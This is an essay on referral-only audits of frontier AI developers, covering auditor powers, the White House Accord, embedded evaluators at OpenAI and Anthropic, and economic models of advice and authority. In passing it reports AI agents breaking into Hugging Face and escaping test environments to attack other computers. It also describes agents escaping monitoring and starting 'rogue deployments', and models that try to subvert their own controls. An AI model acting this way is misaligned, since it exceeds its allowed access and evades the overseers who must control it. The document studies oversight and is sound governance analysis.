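# Referral-only audits of AI developers: what happens to their findings

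## What a referral-only audit is and how AI companies use it

In a referral-only audit, outsiders examine a company and can report their findings to someone inside it, but they cannot make the company act. Accident investigators and ombudsmen often work on similar terms. This has become the usual form of outside scrutiny for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and outsiders need a company's permission to see its unreleased models or training records.

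The auditor produces a finding, which is a conclusion that a control, a claim or a model falls short, together with the evidence. A finding usually comes with a recommendation, the change that the auditor proposes. Both go to a decision-maker, the person or committee inside the company who decides what happens next. In September 2026, six large companies signed an agreement at the White House that commits them to this arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic have since brought outside researchers into their offices, on terms that differ considerably.

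### The powers an auditor can hold

Auditors differ most in what they may do once they have found something. From weakest to strongest, the powers are these:

| Power | What the auditor may do |
|---|---|
| Examine | Read documents, question staff, run tests on a model |
| Refer | Hand findings to a decision-maker in the company |
| Publish | Tell the public without the company's consent |
| Escalate | Take an unanswered finding to a higher or outside body |
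| Order | Require a change, with a penalty for refusal |
| Block | Stop the training, use or sale of a model until the fault is gone |

A referral-only auditor can examine and refer, but the limits on its power to publish and escalate are less clear. A company may keep a right of publication review, which lets it read the auditor's text before release and redact or veto it. An auditor that needs the company's approval has no real power to publish, but one that only has to remove customer data nearly does. The auditor may also take a complaint beyond a manager to the company's board, which keeps the complaint inside the company. If it takes the complaint to a regulator, the audit is no longer referral-only.

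The order is also rough. American bank examiners can order a bank to change its ways, yet the law keeps their reports confidential.

Several related activities resemble referral-only audits. Internal auditors study the same controls, but they work for the company. A certifier measures a company against a written standard and grants or withholds a certificate. Customers may refuse to buy without one, so withholding it puts commercial pressure on the company that a referral does not. Government inspectors enter by legal right and can usually order a repair. The US government's scrutiny of frontier models before release, which the president ordered in June 2026, differs because companies take part voluntarily, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). Red-teamers are paid to make a model misbehave.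 An audit may use their results as evidence, but a successful attack doesn't show whether the company's controls would have caught the failure in ordinary use.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drew on nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and sorted auditors by their distance from the developer: the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and independent outsiders such as public bodies. The evaluators now at OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the second group because the developer selected them, even if they refuse its money. The paper divides an audit into developing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence, and a different party can carry out each step. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies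 judge only the auditors. The steps don't cover what happens after the judgement, but Stein and colleagues advise AI developers to commit in advance to particular actions for particular audit results.

### From agreed scope to later check

Suppose a company uses thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) to work on its own research code. A separate program, the monitor, reads the agents' logs and raises an alarm when an agent does something it should not. An outside auditor checks whether the monitor works. The company and the auditor are invented, but each stage of the process has a real counterpart.

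They first agree on a scope, which here is only the monitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is doing similarly limited work at OpenAI. The first phase covers a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

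Next the company gives the auditors logins, documents and the names of people to talk to. Auditors often discover halfway through that they need more access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes one way to handle this. Transluce may request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

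The hypothetical auditor uses its access to compare the company's list of running agents with the monitor's logs. It discovers that agents started through an old job queue never reach the monitor, so one agent in eight runs unmonitored. The auditor writes this up, and the company sees the draft before anyone else.

At the draft stage the company can correct mistakes, ask for redactions and, if it works quickly, fix the fault. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the seven principles for outside assessors OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before publication. A delay clearly makes sense when the fault is a security hole that a reader could exploit. It also means that the public may learn of the fault and the fix on the same day. The company's comments can also change the auditor's text. For example, METR (2026) updated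 a review in anticipation of Anthropic's changes to its risk report, a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are.

Then the finding goes to the decision-maker, the company tells the auditor what it has decided, and someone later checks that the promised change exists and works. These last steps are the least settled in practice. Transluce's published terms cover access, pay, staffing, disputes and publication. They do not require OpenAI to answer a finding or provide for a return visit to check on it, although both sides intend a broader assessment in early 2027.

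### Five fates of a finding

In this hypothetical example, the auditor recommends that the company connect the job queue to the monitor before its next large training run and let the auditor sample the logs afterwards. What can happen to these recommendations?

The company may have *acted on* the finding. In that case, it connects the queue in time, and when the auditor samples the logs, the agents that had been missing appear in them.

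The company may have *narrowed* the finding by adopting a smaller version of the recommendation, such as connecting only jobs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. Most of the unwatched agents then stay unwatched, but the company can truthfully say that it responded. Narrowing can also happen months earlier, when the scope is agreed. If the company had kept the job queue out of scope, the auditor would have found a monitor that was working properly.

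The company may have *deferred* the change, meaning that it agreed fully with the auditor and named an engineer to do it, but set a date after the training run that worried the auditor.

The company may have *declined with reasons*. For example, it may write back that agents in the old queue cannot reach the internet or the model's code, and that the engineers would do more good elsewhere. The auditor may disagree, but now has specific reasons to respond to.

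Or it may have *ignored* the finding. Nobody replies, or somebody replies with thanks, and the queue runs on as before.

A refusal with reasons can be the right outcome, because auditors make mistakes and some repairs are not worth making. Deferral is the hardest outcome to judge at the time. If the date passes without a change or a new date, the finding has in effect been ignored. "Comply or explain" rules, which require a company either to carry out a recommendation or to give written reasons for not doing so, are meant to stop companies from ignoring findings by making silence a breach. Without such a rule, or an auditor who can publish, people outside the company cannot tell which of the five outcomes a finding has met.

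### Who decides inside the company

Most large developers chose their decision-makers in the safety policies they began publishing in 2023, before the current wave of auditors arrived. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies in December 2025. All twelve provided for some accountability, such as board or third-party oversight, and nine set conditions for halting a planned deployment.

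Serious safety questions at OpenAI go first to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff that reviews and approves the company's threat models, meaning its accounts of how a model could cause severe harm. The group's role is advisory. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can reverse it. Transluce describes that committee as an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can escalate beyond its contact and the executives to the committee, or approach the committee directly.

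The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, and had them share it with the board. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the steps may differ today. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sent plans for dealing with a dangerous capability to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council. Meta's framework from the same month referred to senior-level decision-makers without assigning the job to a specific office.

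On paper, an auditor's findings go mostly to executives, and often to people who are also responsible for launch dates. A board committee is less involved in launch schedules, but its members still owe their duties to the company.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence names a board committee as the reader of audit findings. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general. The document consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its other title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

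It asks each company for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company remedies the issues it identifies.
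- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole, receives reports from the control teams and from both the internal and the external auditors, and ensures that the company remedies identified issues.

This is almost purely a referral-only audit. The outside auditor assesses and reports, while the internal team and the committee are responsible for fixing problems. The auditor assesses whether the controls work, not whether the company should release a particular model. How much the committee has promised depends on what "identified issues" means. If an auditor's finding counts as an identified issue as soon as the auditor writes it down, the committee has promised to see it fixed. If the committee may first decide whether the finding is an issue, it has promised much less, and all five fates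 remain possible.

The Accord leaves practical matters to the companies. Business Standard notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method; the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. The Accord sets no deadline for responding to a finding, does not require anyone to publish findings, and sets no penalty for neglecting them. The subheading of Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, is "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai has a stake in the answer because her firm sells AI assurance. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes the lack of a formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the pact "morally binding", and its text acknowledges that legislators may one day make it law. Whether directors who ignore an auditor already risk liability is a question of corporate law that the Accord does not explicitly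 address.

When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that day. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose its own auditor and perhaps pay for it. It is a little odd that an auditor could start work a month before the first meeting of the committee that should read its reports. All these dates concern setting up the audit system, and how long a company may take to deal with a finding remains unspecified, as it was in September.

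Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have named organisations to fill the outside role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI said that the four organisations it brought in during November support its commitments under the Accord. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced its own evaluators in October. Both companies had already promised something more demanding.

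### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September, before the Accord, Amodei proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies bring in outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with continuing access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match the offer, and spoke of "employee-like access".

The summer's accidents had strengthened the case for embedded evaluators. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test, which examines the finished model shortly before release, could not have caught this because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model can do serious harm while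 only the company's own staff are using it, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator who sees neither the training nor the procedures can say little about them. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, has since become an embedded evaluator itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing still holds.

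Anthropic was the first to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The company said that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the material would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders who have seen the material can vouch for the conclusions. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in limited areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

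UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system for outside evaluators, with METR so far the only one at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, so they are referral-only auditors in the full sense. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic compares the system to stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR does work inside the company as those inspectors do, but unlike them it is free to publish and cannot order the company to do anything.

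Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will fund that work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had argued against ties of this sort in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI followed a month later, on 16 November, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work on different terms.

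Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the point independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

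Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of OpenAI's board, will receive all the findings unredacted. The audit is therefore referral-only for internal models, though Transluce can also publish findings about released ones. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns.

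Transluce says its terms do not amount to employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees at all. Von Arx adds that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where a newcomer would learn what colleagues worry about. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

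The reply about missing standards is partly fair, but it does not explain the gap, because Anthropic had agreed much broader terms with METR a month earlier, also without a standard to follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord and omitted the September pledge. The Accord calls only for an outsider to check the controls and report to the board, so OpenAI's programme looks generous by comparison, with its public reports and access to training data. But it only partly delivers "employee-like access". Transluce's six weeks run into January, so the first findings under its terms will probably reach OpenAI's board committee in 2027.

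## The case for leaving the decision with the company

Supporters of referral-only audits think an AI company should listen to outsiders' findings and then decide for itself what to do. The White House Accord rests on that principle. Its opening states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Not every signatory thinks the Accord goes far enough. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

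Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang have most plainly defended leaving the decision with the company. Zuckerberg wrote in September that every lab has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely (AP, 2026). Huang told a business audience that a company unsure of a product's safety should hold it back, and that this takes no new law: "We just need companies to decide that" (Zee News, *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein*).

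The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave a more technical account in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says outsiders can check a developer's own tests, run different ones, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum writes that these assessments complement internal safety work and corporate governance but "do not replace" them. It takes for granted that outsiders inform a decision and the developer makes it, and doesn't argue against binding powers.

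The case for this position rests on four arguments, which concern knowledge, candour, the state of the science and responsibility.

### Failures of knowledge

The argument from knowledge has three premises: companies already want to avoid serious accidents, accidents usually happen because the people in charge did not know about a fault, and they learn about such faults from good findings. If all three are true, an auditor who can only refer findings will prevent most of the accidents that an auditor with a veto would prevent.

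Zuckerberg's argument for the first premise is financial. Labs face "significant" liability for harm, he said, and a lab that neglects alignment (making models do what people intend) will fall behind its competitors, according to Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. This year's accidents give the second premise some support, because a company that doesn't know what its models are doing needs somebody to tell it. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge.

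Economists have a well-known explanation of why a company might follow advice it is free to ignore. In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who has formal authority but knows little about a question will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority.

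As a simplified example, suppose the hypothetical company from the previous section, whose old job queue hid one agent in eight from the monitor, has several possible repairs. The best one is worth 1 to the company, doing nothing is worth 0, and a bad repair is worth −1. The company's engineers identify the best repair with probability 0.2, and the auditor independently identifies its own favourite with probability 0.8. The company and the auditor want much the same thing, so the auditor's favourite is also the company's best repair with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is a bad repair for the company.

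- With probability 0.2 the engineers know the answer, and the company does as they say.
- With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 only the auditor has an answer. Following it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, which is better than nothing, so the company follows it.
- With probability 0.16 nobody knows, and the company does nothing.

The auditor has no power, yet it decides the outcome in 64% of cases. It also raises the company's expected benefit from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.712.

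The company's and the auditor's interests don't have to match closely. If the auditor's preferred option suits the company with probability *a*, following it is worth 2*a* − 1, so the company goes along whenever *a* is above one half. Below that, it rejects everything the auditor proposes, and the auditor's 64% drops to zero. Aghion and Tirole also identified a drawback of keeping formal authority at the top, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look hard for the answer.

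### When the auditor and the company want different things

In the example, the auditor always named its true favourite. But an auditor who wants more caution than the company does may be tempted to exaggerate. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the consequences in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), for an adviser who faces no penalty for what they say and whose statements can't be checked.

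Suppose the danger from a model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the auditor knows the value. The company wants precautions that exactly match the danger, while the auditor wants them 0.1 higher, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the precautions taken and those it wants. If the company believed the auditor's reports, the auditor would report 0.6 when the danger was 0.5. The company would learn to subtract 0.1, the auditor would then add more, and soon the company could not believe any precise number.

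The auditor can credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and the company responds with precautions of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. At exactly 0.3 the auditor would like precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie in either direction. If the two sides are only 0.05 apart, the auditor can credibly distinguish three grades of danger. If they are 0.25 or more apart, the company learns nothing from the auditor's report.

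This result poses another problem for defenders of referral. Wouter Dessein showed in "Authority and Communication in Organizations" (2002) that a decision-maker can do better by handing over the decision than by relying on imprecise advice. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the company's average loss, by its own standards, is about 0.031 if it keeps the decision and 0.01 if it lets the auditor decide.

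This applies less strongly to real audits, for two reasons. First, a finding comes with evidence, and it is hard to exaggerate a log that shows an unmonitored agent. The theory therefore fits an auditor's overall judgement of how dangerous a model is much better than it fits a specific fault. Second, Dessein's comparison assumes that the auditor knows everything relevant and the company knows nothing, whereas the Forum stresses that internal teams know their own systems deeply. So referral should work best for faults that an auditor can demonstrate, at a company that would want them fixed.

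### A company that knows the risk and goes ahead

A company competing with rivals may fully understand an audit finding and still launch without fixing the problem, because it would lose customers by delaying and the harm would fall largely on other people. Giving the company more information does not change these incentives.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. Months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to The New York Times, which saw the messages, the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. Outside security researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded the bugs they reported. An OpenAI spokesman said the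 company takes such concerns seriously and acted immediately on the researchers' reports.

According to the newspaper, the executives' answer was about the schedule, and they did not dispute that the monitoring was poor. This is evidence against the premise that companies fail mainly because they lack knowledge, at least when a launch date is at stake.

Companies make such decisions under commercial pressure. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked, but that competition drove much of their progress, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing for enormous stock market listings. OpenAI has since put its listing off. But Altman, speaking at the same event as Huang, criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if their competitors are, and said of the duty to act well that "there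 should be no qualifier on that".

Defenders of referral have two replies. The first is that companies do sometimes accept delays. Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to strengthen its security, and Zuckerberg stressed that it had not waited for anyone else to do the same. But this is his own account, and an internal decision to delay is weaker evidence than a company giving up a launch date because an outsider told it to. The second reply is that an independent auditor reporting to a board committee is in a much better position than two employees writing to busy executives. I find this more persuasive, but it is a reason to choose carefully who receives a finding. Defenders who make this argument also concede that knowledge is not enough if it reaches someone whose main job is to ship the product.

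### Access in exchange for restraint

The candour argument is that an auditor with a veto will see less. Outsiders enter AI companies by permission, and before a company opens a file to them, it will consider how doing so could harm it. The potential harm is greater if the reader can halt a launch, and a veto is useless against a fault that the auditor never sees. Crawford and Sobel's result supports this argument with the roles reversed, because once the auditor decides, the company becomes the informed adviser and has a reason to be vague.

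METR's work offers the best evidence for the argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. It could hardly have judged this without such access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also draws on what companies told it privately about incidents involving their agents.

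In return, METR is discreet. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes animal codenames for unreleased models, mock questioning to train new staff, and a rule against commenting on labs based on non-public information. In the discussion under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, one commenter wrote that sharing a model is technically as easy as clicking a button once the system is set up. The company needs to trust that the evaluator won't leak information or damage its reputation.

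Because of this discretion, readers outside the companies get only part of the candour that the evaluators get. In the 2026 exercise, any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its non-public information. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected these choices, though it stands by its conclusions.

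A more serious objection is that evaluators have recently gained access and independence together. The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report, yet they gave METR more direct access to non-public information than evaluators had received before. Anthropic then gave METR employee-like access and broad freedom to publish. If candour depended on keeping auditors weak, companies should have shared less as METR became more independent. Defenders can answer that METR had spent years earning this trust, and that publishing a criticism is much less threatening than blocking a model. That is fair, but none of the evaluators now at OpenAI or Anthropic has a veto, so nobody has tested the most important step, which is giving an evaluator the power to block a model. A law could also force companies to open their files, though it would have more trouble making an engineer mention a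 hunch.

### A young science

A binding verdict needs a threshold and a test that can reliably tell whether a model has crossed it. Evaluators often lack both. The Frontier Model Forum points out that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's results, that models do not always behave the same way twice, and that a hacking contest may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack real systems. No technical standards exist for these evaluations, so assessors design them differently and their results are hard to compare. If a model is close to the threshold, whether it may launch could depend on who tests it. An assessor with a veto would have to reduce this uncertainty to a yes or a no, while an adviser can explain it to the company.

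Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) adds that tests of a model's behaviour can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, not that it is absent. A better test might still bring out a capability that earlier tests missed.

However, this limitation counts mainly against certificates of safety. To block a model, an auditor needs to show that a danger exists, which tests can do. Many findings don't depend on the science of evaluation at all. For example, two competent engineers should agree on whether a monitor receives the logs of every agent, because that is a question about ordinary software. And if the tests are too unreliable for an outsider to act on, they are also a poor basis for the company's own decision to launch.

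The best argument for leaving the decision with the company is that a dangerous capability does not by itself make a launch dangerous. The danger also depends on the safeguards around the model, who can use it and how often the behaviour occurs, and the company can revise its judgement of these factors faster than a formal order can be revised. This justifies caution about vetoes over whole models, but it is a much weaker defence of leaving an obvious gap in monitoring unfixed.

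### Keeping responsibility in one place

The last argument is about blame. The company builds the model, knows it best and can switch it off. If an outsider shares the decision, the company can share the blame when something goes wrong, which gives it less reason to be careful. So the decision should stay with the company, which bears the consequences. Basu reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, praised the Accord in these terms, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

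Apollo's 2023 essay warns that companies might do less safety work of their own because they expect auditors to catch the problems, and that after an accident they might use the auditors as legal shields. The same essay concludes that recommendations need regulatory authority behind them, because companies could otherwise ignore them. The two positions are compatible. Binding recommendations need not relieve a company of responsibility, just as a driver whose car must pass an inspection is still responsible for driving it safely. A company can also hide behind an audit it was free to ignore, by telling the public that outsiders had examined its controls.

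Defenders can reply that a company can deflect blame more easily with an inspector's approval than with an adviser's letter, and that a company that rejects a written warning has nobody else to blame. This argument holds only if outsiders can eventually see a record of the warning. Otherwise, the company keeps the decision and may escape the responsibility that was supposed to come with it.

### Evidence that would refute the view

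The argument from knowledge would fail if companies repeatedly accepted that a finding was correct and had the means to fix the fault, but went ahead without fixing it or missed the date they had promised. An isolated case would not be enough, nor would a refusal with good reasons. Repeated failures to act just before launches would be particularly damaging to the argument, because they would show that the companies knew about the risk and put the schedule first. To recognise this pattern, an observer would need to know both whether the company agreed with each finding and what it did about it.

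The candour argument would fail if an auditor with the power to block a model received as much information as METR does now. It would also be weaker if companies turned out to be hiding serious incidents from auditors who can only refer, since limiting auditors to referral would then have done little to make companies candid. The argument from immature science would no longer be convincing if teams tested the same models independently and consistently reached the same verdict. And if companies cut back their own checks after bringing in referral-only auditors, or cited the audits to deflect blame after an accident, it would be hard to argue that referral keeps responsibility in one place.

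The case for leaving the decision with the company would be weakened most if companies often accepted findings and then neglected them. The arguments from candour and immature science are reasons to think a veto might be harmful or unreliable, but they support referral only if companies generally act on what they learn.

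## The case for giving auditors more than referral

Critics who expect companies to neglect costly findings disagree about the remedy. Some would leave the decision with the company but require it to answer each finding in writing and let an outsider, such as a regulator, read both. The company could still launch a model after giving a poor answer. Others want an outsider who can order the company to stop.

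### A finding with an outside reader

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed version of the outside-reader proposal. It calls for outsiders with deep access to confidential material to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare the developer's practices with relevant standards. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people who would do this work helped design it.

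One argument for giving auditors more than referral is that a company's own checks fall short for two reasons. The first, which defenders of referral would accept, is that insiders cannot foresee every risk and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. The second is that commercial pressure reaches safety teams too and can push them to narrow their work or sign off early.

Brundage and colleagues would therefore send the full report to the board, the executives and, in some cases, a regulator, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. The company would be allowed to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions. Each finding would include the assumptions behind it and expire when they stopped being true, so a company could not keep advertising a clean audit of a system it had since rebuilt. They also grade audits by how much the auditors have to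 take on trust.

These readers can put pressure on the company without a veto. Governments could refuse to buy from developers that haven't passed an audit, and insurers could charge those developers more. At present, the authors argue, a careless developer can make much the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, because customers can't tell the two developers apart.

This only works if readers can trust the auditors. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of American listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit whose standards need final government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between audit firms and AI companies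 would have to wait before starting the new job.

The paper cites tests by British and American government institutes as evidence that outside scrutiny works. These tests found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. But the developers took part voluntarily and nobody ordered the fixes, so these cases support referral at least as well as they support giving auditors more power.

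An outside reader is more useful if the company must answer the auditor's findings in writing. In the invented example, the company's monitor missed some of its agents. A regulator who received the finding alone would know only that a gap had existed. If the company also had to explain why it left the gap open, it might write that those agents could not reach the internet, and the regulator could ask somebody to check that claim. Without an outside reader, the written answer would go only to an auditor whom the company chose and may not hire again.

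In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab writes that New York's law on frontier models makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use rigorous ones or give the state the results. Schwab wants the results to reach someone with the expertise and authority to act on them, and would ban confidentiality agreements that keep findings from regulators. Under this proposal, an independent body would accredit assessors, and developers could choose their own only during a transition of perhaps eighteen months.

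Schwab also points out that the Act gives developers a perverse incentive to promise little, because they break it if they fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. An auditor who checks only whether a company kept its promises would give a good report to one that followed a weak framework. Schwab would therefore have assessors judge the framework as well, but admits that no authoritative standard for doing so exists yet.

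### Audit-washing

An audit can also do harm by making a company look better than it is without changing its conduct, a charge known as "audit-washing". *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) examines the problem for algorithms that help provide public and private services. According to HCLTech's *AI audit washing*, Goodman and Trehu warned that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce. Referral-only audits are particularly exposed to this charge because a company can announce the audit when it begins, while nobody outside learns what happened to the findings.

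In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) describe a less obvious version of what they call "safety-washing". They argue that an audit a company cannot fail does not serve its full purpose. Financial auditors report a material misstatement even if the company then corrects it, because a company that misled them once may have done so elsewhere. An AI developer, however, can receive a finding under a confidentiality agreement, retrain the model until the fault stops appearing, and release it as audited.

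The fix in such a case may work, and defenders of referral could count it as a success. But the public does not learn that the company's own checks missed the fault, and other developers don't learn how to prevent it. The repair may also be shallow, since a user can sometimes undo safety training by training the model further. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report the failure even after a successful repair. OpenAI's principles for assessors give a company time to fix a fault before publication, which is acceptable on this view if the eventual report still describes the fault. Manheim and colleagues also want the confidentiality agreements to be public, so that readers know what an auditor may have had to leave out.

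The proposed remedy is a standing board that keeps audit standards up to date. Its proponents mostly think an audit should establish facts and leave the rules to regulators and the public. But they also write that standards bodies should define tests a model must pass, and that its development or release should halt if it fails, which goes well beyond the role of an outside reader.

Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, proposed an audit oversight board, as Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reports. The board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work. A national incident-reporting system would show which products most needed an audit, and a regulator, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, would obtain the data for certified auditors. The auditors would have no contract with the company. Because the company would neither pick the auditor nor set the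 terms, it would have much less opportunity for audit-washing.

Raji focused mainly on products already in use, such as software that helps to decide who gets credit or whom the police arrest. People harmed by such software can report it. A frontier model that only its developer's staff can use has no customers to complain, so incident reports would be a poor guide to where auditors should look. The oversight board would apply more easily to frontier models. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, called AI auditing practice "muddled and imprecise", and a board that certified auditors would at least give the word "audit" a more definite meaning.

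### A power to block

An outside auditor can tell the public that a model is dangerous while the model is still running, but some critics think this is not enough. In May 2026, reports emerged that the White House might vet new models without necessarily being able to block them. Hatheway objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a safety system should not depend on which chief executive is in charge.

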